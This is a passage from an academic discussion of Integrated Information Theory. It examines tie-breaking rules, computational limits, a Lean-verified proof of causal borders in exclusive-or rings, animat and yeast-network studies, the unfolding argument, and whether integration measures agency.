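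| Proposed rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Choose the largest purview | Gives one positive value for each of the ten systems, but tied purviews can be the same size |
| Choose the smallest purview | Leaves most of the ties in place |
| Add up the tied values | Always gives one answer, but ignores the shape of the probabilities and gives zero for some integrated systems |
| Choose none of the tied purviews | Always gives one answer, but gives zero for the AND and OR gates |

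Oizumi and colleagues suggested the first rule, and the standard software uses it. The rule works for the ten systems mainly because most of their gates have two inputs, so there is only one largest purview. Hanson and Walker find that ties remain under this rule in a network of three gates that each follow the majority of all three. The software then takes whichever purview comes first in its list.

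Hanson and Walker also argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but their argument contains a counting mistake. They say there are at most n² ways to distribute n equal units of probability over n states. But three units can be distributed over three states in ten ways, which is more than 3² = 9, and the number of ways grows much faster than n² for larger n. Whether ties are common in large systems is therefore still an open question.

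A supporter of IIT could reply that exact ties need exact symmetry, which gates have but living things don't. No two synapses have precisely the same strength, so one purview would always rank slightly above the others. This is probably true, and it would give each real system a single score, but that score would depend on minute differences. In the AND gate example, a tiny change in the strength of one connection could change which purview ranks first, and A's contribution would jump from 0.069 to 0.139.

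### Do the 2023 rules settle it?

The 2023 version avoids this particular problem because it selects the border before evaluating any mechanisms. Ties between a mechanism's purviews can still change Φ, the quantity of consciousness, but not the border.

Albantakis and colleagues give rules for other ties that can arise in the newer calculation. If two possible next states tie for the most intrinsic information, the system specifies the one with more integrated information. If two cuts tie for the smallest loss per connection, the score is the larger of the two total losses. Marshall and colleagues add in *System Integrated Information* that a tie doesn't need to be resolved if both options give the same score.

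The second rule matters even for two elements that copy each other. Cutting one connection loses 1 bit and cutting both loses 2 bits, so each cut loses 1 bit per connection. Under the second rule, the pair then scores 2 bits rather than 1. This does not change the border of the small loop between a sensor and a motor, because every other set in that network still scores zero.

These rules give every set a single score, but two overlapping sets can have the same score, and the rule for such ties is less satisfactory. Suppose three elements, A, B and C, stand in a row. A and B together score 0.3, as do B and C, and all three together score 0.2. Albantakis and colleagues discard both tied pairs and choose the highest-scoring remaining set that isn't tied, which is all three elements. The reason for exclusion was that "what exists is what exists the most", but here the set that exists scores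 lower than the two discarded. If we strengthen the link between A and B very slightly, the border shrinks from all three elements to just A and B.

Mayeux, who translated IIT 4.0 into the proof-checking language Lean, defines a complex as a set with strictly more integrated information than any set overlapping it. By that definition, none of the three candidates in this example has a border. Careful readers of the theory can therefore disagree about the borders in a tied network.

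A small change in a network can also make its score jump. Suppose one cut loses 0.3 bits over three connections and another loses 0.8 over eight. Both lose 0.1 per connection, and this tie gives a score of 0.8. If the second cut lost 0.81 instead, the first would be the weakest cut and the score would fall to 0.3. Strengthening a system's connections can therefore make it count as much less integrated. Each network still has one answer, but these jumps make it risky to rely on a border calculated from estimated connection strengths.

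The versions of the theory also disagree with one another. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, compares four of them on pairs of deterministic gates, averaging the cause side of the score over all states:

| Pair of elements | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
| An AND gate, and an element that copies it | 1.189 | 2.207 | 0.750 | 0 |
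| An AND gate and an exclusive-or gate | 1.189 | 1.665 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Two exclusive-or gates | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The AND gate and its copier rank first under the 2014 version of the formula and third under the 2023 version. The table compares separate networks, not overlapping sets within one network, so it does not show a border moving. But IIT places borders by ranking sets, and the ranking here depends on which version is used.

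The zeros in the last column come from the latest version's rule against deterministic systems. Griffith sees no theoretical reason for this rule. The yeast model is deterministic, so under this version none of its proteins has a border, alone or together. Real proteins are noisy, so a fair test of the latest formula would need a noisy version of the model.

### Why exact results stop at about a dozen elements

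These problems would be easier to judge if we could calculate borders for larger systems, but there are too many combinations to check. Hanson and Walker estimate the work for the 2014 version by counting the options for each element. An element inside the candidate system can be on either side of the system's cut (2 options), in or out of the mechanism being tested (2), and either outside the purview or on either side of the purview's own cut (3). That makes 12 combinations per element, so a candidate with n elements needs about 12ⁿ comparisons. An element can also be outside the candidate, so searching a whole network of m elements takes about 13ᵐ.

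For the eight connected yeast proteins, 13⁸ is about 816 million. The standard software's developers had published a much steeper estimate, 53ᵐ, but Hanson and Walker point out that the software's recorded running times are much closer to their own estimate: 1 second for three elements, 16 seconds for five and 9,900 seconds for seven. If each further element multiplies the time by 13, ten elements would take about eight months and twelve more than a century. Faster computers and more efficient programs help, but a machine 13 times as fast can handle only one more element in the same time.

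The 2023 version skips the mechanisms in the search for a border, which greatly reduces the computation, but it allows many more cuts. Eight elements have 254 one-way cuts in the 2014 version. The 2023 version has about 680,000 ways to divide them into parts and choose which directions to cut, though some of these are the same cut. Mayeux puts the practical limit for exact results at "roughly a dozen units".

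Researchers can go further by approximating the calculation, as Marshall and colleagues did with the yeast proteins. But small errors can change where the border falls, because the set with the highest integrated information may score only slightly above the alternatives.

### A border proved for rings of any size

Mayeux's theorem about rings, published in October 2026, is the first mathematical proof of a border. Such proofs can cover systems that no computer could search. Each element of the ring turns on if an odd number of elements were on among itself and its next two neighbours. If the ring has at least eight elements and their number is not a multiple of three, every smaller set scores below 4. The theorem puts the whole ring above 4, while the written argument gives at least 4, which is still higher than any smaller set. The proof assistant Lean has checked every step. Mayeux chose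 the statements to prove, and AI models wrote most of the formal proofs.

The proof works because exclusive-or gates make the loss from a cut easy to count. If a cut replaces any of an element's inputs with noise, the element's next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a loss of exactly 1 bit. The total loss in bits is therefore the number of elements whose inputs the cut affects. The cause side gives the same count, because each state of the ring has exactly one predecessor when the number of elements is not a multiple of three.

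The next step is to find the weakest cut, meaning the one with the smallest loss per possible connection. For a ring of eight, Mayeux's inequalities give these limits:

| Bits lost | Connections severed | Loss per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | At most 16 | At least 0.125 |
| 3 | At most 26 | At least 0.115 |
| 4 | At least 36, for one particular cut | At most 0.111 |

The cut in the last row divides the ring into three arcs. It loses less per connection than any cut that damages three elements or fewer, so the weakest cut must lose at least 4 bits.

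Removing even one element from the ring creates a gap. Next to the gap, there is always a cut that splits the remaining elements roughly in half but damages only one of them. Mayeux uses this cut to show that a set of k elements can score at most 4k/(k + 1), which is always below 4. For seven of the eight elements, the limit is 3.5.

This result holds however we break ties between cuts, because every cut that ties for the weakest loses at least 4 bits. Without dividing by the number of connections, though, the score would be the smallest number of bits that any cut loses, so the whole ring would score 1 and the proof would fail.

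The theorem shows that IIT 4.0's requirements can be met in more than a few tiny examples. It also holds in every state of the ring, so the border is the same in all of them. Mayeux proved separately that Φ becomes very large when every element is on. In a ring of 20, it exceeds 26 million, whichever way we break the ties between purviews.

However, we can learn little about agents from the theorem, because the ring is the entire model. The theorem ranks a whole above its parts and does not separate an agent from an environment. If we added elements that only receive signals from the ring, they would stay outside the border because they send nothing back. But an agent's surroundings also influence the agent. Adding elements that both affect the ring and respond to it would create new candidate sets that the theorem does not cover, and one of them might score higher than the ring.

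### Real physical systems

All these results concern models with a fixed list of elements, each with a few possible states. Barrett and colleagues argue that IIT's measures are not well defined for real physical systems, even in principle, and that this problem is separate from the amount of computation the measures require.

Barrett and colleagues' main argument is that IIT's calculation has no definite result for descriptions with memory. The calculation requires the probability of the next state given only the present one. Suppose a lamp on a hidden timer lights up every third second. If the lamp is off now, whether it will be on next depends on how long it has been off, so its present state does not determine the probability. Adding the timer to the model does not solve the problem, because IIT defines the true scale as the one with the highest score among all possible descriptions. The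 description without the timer must therefore be scored too, and there is no definite way to do so. Barrett and colleagues point out that the usual descriptions of brains have memory in this sense.

An obvious repair is to treat the hidden states as equally likely, as IIT already does with earlier states. Two timer settings are compatible with the lamp being off, and one of them leads to it turning on, so the probability would be 1/2. This works for the lamp, but Barrett and colleagues reply that a similar repair, which treats all past histories as equally likely, does not always converge on an answer as the histories get longer. They suggest that IIT may have to work from the present state alone, which would be a major change for a theory about causes and effects.

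A supporter could instead exclude every description that has memory. The theory would then have a definite set of candidates, but it would exclude most of the descriptions neuroscientists use. We would also need a reason to think that a description with memory cannot pick out something real.

Another difficulty is that many physical quantities vary continuously. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value in a range with no sharp limits, so we cannot give every value equal probability. We can divide the voltage into levels, but the score may then depend on how many levels we use. A quantity that always keeps its value provides 1 bit about its next state if we distinguish two levels and 10 bits if we distinguish 1,024. Noise should limit this growth in a real neuron, because a noisy voltage rarely stays at the same fine level. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody knows whether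 IIT's quantities stay finite in general.

They also object that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields rather than separate units that update in steps. They suggest reformulating IIT for fields, in particular the electromagnetic field. A border would then enclose a region of the field, and neurons would matter because they give the field its complicated shape. Such a theory might place an agent's border somewhere quite different.

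Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge in IIT 4.0 that the assumption of discrete, finite units may be incompatible with current physics. They add that the causal analysis can be extended to finite quantum systems if entangled parts are treated together. This brings the theory closer to physics, but a finite quantum system is still not a continuous field. The possible conflict with physics is less pressing for a biologist, since useful models of cells are nearly always simplified. It is more serious for anyone who says that each piece of matter has exactly one true border, because that claim is about the matter itself and not a model of it.

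Albantakis and colleagues accept that nobody can carry out the full calculation on a realistic system, but they argue that IIT is still testable because it makes predictions that can be checked without it. For example, Φ should be high when people are awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers have tested this by sending a magnetic pulse into the brain and measuring how varied the electrical response is. The response is reliably less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as IIT predicts.

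Albantakis and colleagues call such measures crude approximations of Φ. Barrett and colleagues object that an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the possible error, and these measures have neither. They call the measures proxies, just as a country's economic output is a proxy for its standard of living. They add that other theories of consciousness can arguably explain the same results. The pulse experiments also do not show which neurons are inside the border.

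IIT predicts that the set of neurons with the highest φ_s is the part of the brain that clinical evidence links to consciousness. Researchers can compare this border with the effects of brain injuries, but until someone can calculate φ_s for a brain, they have to estimate from anatomy where the maximum would be. The comparison relies on patients reporting how an injury changed their experience, so there is no similar way to check the borders of most agents, such as whether a yeast cell includes its membrane.

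## Whether internal structure matters when behaviour is the same

IIT calculates a system's causal border from how its parts affect one another, so two systems can do the same things even though only one has a border. Albantakis welcomes this result and argues that whether a goal means anything to a system depends on what the system is, not on what it does. Critics reply that a difference that never shows up in behaviour cannot matter, or at least cannot be tested. Their case is hard to judge because "the same behaviour" can mean anything from succeeding at the same task to giving the same output for every input.

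### The reduced yeast network

The proteins in the yeast model can go through the nine states of normal division without all their connections. Earlier researchers had found the smallest set of connections that reproduces this sequence exactly. Marshall and colleagues compared this reduced network with the full one, which keeps its border around eight proteins in every state they could analyse.

The reduced network as a whole has a Φ of zero because two of its proteins, Rum1 and Wee1, no longer influence any of the others. The remaining six have some integration, but they form a local maximum in only three of the eight states, and none of their combinations is a mechanism. In the full network, at least ten combinations are mechanisms in every state. Marshall and colleagues conclude that a system can perform a biological function without being a causal whole. They suggest that some of the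 chemical systems that came before life may have worked this way without yet being autonomous.

However, the two networks behave alike only along the normal sequence. The extra connections make the full network more robust, because they let more starting states lead to the normal end state. A biologist who knew nothing about the wiring could tell the networks apart by starting them in unusual states. The comparison shows that this one function does not need a border, but the networks with and without a stable border still behave differently.

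### Animats with equal scores

In a feed-forward network, signals run from the sensors towards the motors and never return through other elements, so its Φ is zero under the 2014 version of IIT. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, wanted to know when evolution produces such networks and when it produces integrated ones. They gave animats two sensors, two motors and at most four internal elements, and evolved 50 populations for 60,000 generations in each of four block-catching tasks:

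| Task | Catch | Avoid | Best score with Φ = 0 | Best score overall | Correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size 1 | Size 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| 2 | Size 1 | Size 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | Sizes 1 and 4 | Sizes 2 and 3 | 96.1% | 100%, briefly | 0.27 |
| 4 | Sizes 3 and 6 | Sizes 4 and 5 | 89.8% | 97.7% | 0.50 |

The last column shows how closely Φ and the score rose together over the course of evolution, where 1 would be a perfect match.

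In the first task, 13 populations ended with an animat that makes no mistakes. Six of these animats have an integrated core and seven do not. Albantakis's essay on goals compares one of each kind, both with two internal elements. In the integrated animat, these elements influence each other, so according to IIT, there is a border around them. In the other, each element influences itself, but the two do not form a loop. Albantakis calls this network a cascade of switches and says any border drawn in it would be arbitrary.

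That conclusion depends on the 2014 version of the theory. Under the 2023 version, which allows single-element complexes, the second animat may contain one or two tiny entities. The integrated animat's border also doesn't give it a goal such as catching small blocks. Its two elements can form at most three mechanisms, which Albantakis thinks could at best distinguish "this way" from "that way" or "same" from "different".

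Animats with equal scores can also behave differently. Among all the animats with perfect scores in the first task, the integrated ones had 332 different patterns of behaviour and the others had 44. The two animats show that success does not require a border, but a critic who says that only behaviour matters does not have to treat them as the same.

In the fourth task, every animat that scored above 90% had an integrated core, including the best of them, the block-catcher with the core A, B and C. Disabling one of the sensors in the first task also led to more integration. In both cases the animat needs more memory, and feedback is an efficient way to provide it when there are only four internal elements. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a network with a Φ of zero could solve any task if it had enough elements and time steps. The study is therefore good evidence that integration reduces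 the number of elements a network needs, but only weak evidence that it has any other benefit.

In a follow-up, *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) looked for such a benefit by adding blocks of new sizes to a task that animats had already mastered. When the new blocks fitted the old rule, the integrated animats' scores fell less at first, recovered faster, and were still higher after another 30,000 generations. They report this advantage only for such changes, not for those that were neutral or reversed the rule. The recovery also happened through evolution, so part of the benefit went to the animats' descendants. Still, two animats with equal scores in one environment can score quite differently in the next.

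### Internal causes without an integrated core

In 2021, Albantakis compared many measures of autonomy on agents that follow a winding path. Each agent can sense whether it is on the path, off it or at a turn, and it also receives a symbol that shows which way to turn. It has three motor elements and at most four internal ones. Albantakis evolved 50 populations in each of three conditions and took one agent from the last generation of each:

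| Condition | Meaning of the symbols | Agents that completed every path | Average internal elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed symbols | Always the same | 50 | 1.9 |
| Two changing symbols | New in each trial | 31 | 3.4 |
| Four changing symbols | New in each trial | 16 | 3.4 |

When the meanings change, the agent has to learn and remember what each symbol means, or use a slower strategy. Two of the 16 agents in the last condition ignored the symbols. The analysis covers the 97 agents that completed every path, all of which also completed two new paths. Agents with and without an integrated core appeared in every condition. None is strictly feed-forward, because each has at least one internal element that influences itself.

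Albantakis sorted the measures into three groups. Measures of self-determination show how far an agent determines its own next state. Measures of closure, including Φ and informational closure, show whether it forms a unit separate from its environment. A measure of agency uses α, the strength of actual causes, to calculate what share of the direct causes of the motors' states lies in the internal elements.

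The measures differ considerably. Bertschinger and colleagues' A_m is calculated from recordings and excludes information from the last four sensor readings. It was close to 0 bits with fixed symbols and about 1 bit in the other two conditions, and it hardly varied among agents in the same condition. The extra bit is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols, so the measure reflects the task more than the agent. A version based on interventions varied widely among agents that faced the same task.

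Informational closure showed no clear correlation with Φ. This makes sense, because an agent can respond strongly to its sensors while its internal elements also constrain one another strongly. The share of internal causes did not correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. Three of the agents illustrate how far the measures can come apart:

| Agent's condition | Self-determination | Φ | Share of internal causes |
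|---|---|---|---|
| Two changing symbols | High | High | High |
| Two fixed symbols | Low | Zero | High |
| Two fixed symbols | Intermediate | Intermediate | Low |

The second agent is a problem for the claim that agency requires a causal border. Albantakis's definition of an autonomous agent requires both a causal border and actions that come partly from within. This agent has no integrated core under the 2014 version of IIT, but most of the direct causes of its actions are inside it.

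A defender of IIT can object that "from within" has no clear meaning unless the agent is one thing. The measure treats every element between the sensors and the motors as internal, and the programmer, not IIT, chose those elements. The objection is fair, but it does not show that IIT has to define the inside, because researchers measured to what extent the action came from within without using IIT's border.

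A better reason for caution about this agent is that the measure looks back only one step, so it attributes the action fully to an internal element even if that element merely passes on a sensor's signal. The agent's low self-determination means that its last four sensor readings fix most of its internal state, so its internal elements may do little more than relay signals. Tracing the causes further back, as Juel and colleagues did with other animats, would show how much of the action began inside the agent. Until someone does this, the second agent shows only that a high share of direct internal causes is possible without integration, not that agency is.

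### The unfolding argument

None of these systems behave exactly alike, but systems that do can be built. Suppose that an alarm must stay on after a light flashes. One design uses two elements, A and B. The flash turns on A, A turns on B at the next step, B turns A back on, and so on. The alarm is on whenever either element was on one step earlier. Another design uses a chain of ten elements, each of which copies the one before it, and the alarm is on whenever any of the ten was on one step earlier. The two designs give the same output for the alarm's first ten steps, and a longer chain would match the loop for longer. The loop can have a border, but the chain has a Φ of zero.

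Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn this possibility into an objection to IIT. A feed-forward network can match the outputs of any network with feedback as closely as we like, though it often needs many more elements. They also show how to give a network any chosen function together with as high a Φ as we like. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, and these depend on people's reports of what they experience.
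2. Reports are outputs, so a network with feedback and its feed-forward twin would give the same reports in every experiment.
3. We cannot use brain activity as an independent sign of consciousness, because its relation to consciousness is what we want to explain.
4. No experiment can therefore show that one of the twins is conscious and the other is not.

Stimulating the brain directly does not avoid the problem, because the stimulation is another input. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science. If its supporters insist that the feed-forward twin is unconscious, their only reason is IIT, which makes the argument circular.

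Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, replies that the unfolding argument leaves out first-person experience. Healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, but on IIT's account a feed-forward system that behaves identically has no experience to check. Albantakis concludes that we should test the theory on ourselves and then apply it to other systems. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that this defence undermines IIT's foundations. If the feed-forward system would make the same reports without any experience, experience has no effect on reports, and we have no reason to trust the reports on which IIT bases its axioms.

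This answer is strong, though a supporter of IIT could reply that the axioms come from each person's own experience, not from anyone's reports. That would protect the axioms, but it would also make disagreements about them hard for researchers to settle. The problem may not be specific to IIT. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that a general version of the objection, which allows any substitution that leaves the reports unchanged, also threatens theories that explain consciousness by function or computation.

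### Equivalents of the same size

Hanson and Walker (2019) show in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* that some systems with feedback have feed-forward equivalents with exactly the same number of states. They argue that Φ therefore does not measure efficiency, though a supporter of IIT might hope it does because the chain in the alarm example needs five times as many elements as the loop.

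Two elements are enough to show how this works. In a loop, A copies B, and B takes the opposite of A's state. In a counter, B switches at every step, and A switches only if B was on:

| Present state of A and B | Next state in the loop | Next state in the counter |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 00 |

Both systems cycle through all four states, and swapping the names of states 10 and 11 turns one column of transitions into the other. But A never influences B in the counter, so its two elements together have a Φ of zero. The loop has a border around both elements. The counter has no border under the 2014 version of IIT and a separate border around each element under the 2023 version.

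Hanson and Walker conclude that Φ depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, and that no measure of consciousness should change just because we rename a system's states. Albantakis and Tononi instead conclude from their 5,040 networks with equivalent dynamics that a description of the dynamics leaves out something important.

The right conclusion depends on what the elements are. If A and B are two physical switches, the loop and the counter are different machines, because flipping A by hand changes what B does next in the loop but never in the counter, whatever we name the states. If the system is instead a dial with four positions, it is arbitrary whether we call the third position 10 or 11, and a modeller who describes the dial as two elements could get either result. It is safer to treat the dial as a single element with four states. Hanson and Walker's objection is therefore a good reason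 to choose elements carefully, but it does not count against borders among parts that we can set separately.

The same-size construction also works only for systems whose states fall into suitable groups that move together. A general theorem guarantees that every system of this type has a feed-forward equivalent, but the equivalent may need more states than the original.

### What remains of the objection for agency

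The unfolding argument is a much weaker objection to a theory of borders than to a theory of consciousness. Its third premise rules out internal measurements as evidence because we don't know how they relate to experience. But a causal border consists of internal causes and effects, so an experiment that reveals these is direct evidence about the border and doesn't depend on anyone's report.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed a network of four noisy elements with feedback and a feed-forward chain that has the same relation between input and output at a given delay. The feedback network has a φ_s of 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. No number of experiments on inputs and outputs at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single internal element distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, even if the recording is wrong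 10% of the time. Recording all four takes about four trials.

Internal evidence has to be fairly complete, though. When one of the four elements is not recorded, the same data can fit networks whose φ_s ranges from 0 to 1.13 bits, close to the maximum of 1.21 for a system of this size. Biologists can rarely record every relevant part of a cell, so they may be unable to test a border in practice even if it is testable in principle.

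Even if we can measure the border, we still need a reason to think that agency depends on it. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by how it would adapt if its actions had different effects. By that definition, a feed-forward twin that responded to all such changes as the original does would also be an agent. The known benefits of integration don't show that a border matters to agency when behaviour is the same. Integrated systems are robust, need fewer elements and recover quickly from a change of task. These benefits can explain why evolution would favour integrated systems, but robustness and recovery are differences in behaviour, and the number of elements is a difference in size.

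The border does predict what happens when we interfere with the parts. If we flip A in the counter, B is unaffected, but the same change in the loop spreads to both elements. This matters to a doctor or an engineer who wants to know how damage will spread. It gives us less reason to say that the loop is an agent and the counter is not. IIT's distinction is useful to someone who thinks an agent must be one thing rather than several things working together, but someone who defines agents by what they do can accept every calculation and still see no reason to care about the distinction.

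Similar reasoning leads supporters of IIT to deny that a computer gains a network's border by simulating it. Albantakis describes a model by Findlay and colleagues (2024) in which a simple computer simulates a small integrated system but has a very different causal structure. On this view, the animats' borders belong to the modelled networks, and the computers that ran the simulations need not contain anything with the same borders. A functionalist can answer that the simulation reproduces the organisation that matters, which is the computation rather than the circuits that carry it out. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat this as a disagreement about which level of description is critical for consciousness. For agency, the functionalist answer is more persuasive when a simulation controls a real body, because its outputs then have the same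 effects on the world as the original's would.

### Integration as a measure of agency

Φ is hard to connect with experience, so perhaps it measures something else. Desmond and Huneman (2022), in *The integrated information theory of agency*, propose that measures of integration are easier to interpret as measures of agency than of consciousness. They describe agency as a bow-tie pattern, in which a few goals at the knot connect many possible states of the environment with many possible behaviours. For example, an animal that wants to stay warm may respond to wind, rain or nightfall by digging, huddling or moving on. Goals in this sense describe behaviour, so we do not have to explain why the pattern should feel like anything.

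The proposal avoids the unfolding argument, but Φ is a poor measure of the pattern it describes. A feed-forward network that passes signals from many sensors through a few internal elements to many motors would have the shape of a bow tie but a Φ of zero. Desmond and Huneman would need to measure how much the middle of the network connects inputs to outputs, rather than how much its parts constrain one another. They also regard attributing agency as a way of explaining complicated behaviour, not as a claim about what the world contains. This view is closer to letting the observer choose the border than to IIT.

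In *To be or to know?*, a commentary in the same journal issue, Albantakis (2022) defends IIT's axioms as basic properties of every experience, and so keeps the link with consciousness that Desmond and Huneman want to loosen. Albantakis's 2021 comparison is more relevant to their proposal. In it, Albantakis lists Φ as a measure of closure and uses the causes of the motors' states to measure agency. On this approach, Φ can help to establish whether there is a single thing that could act, but finding out whether it did act requires a separate analysis.
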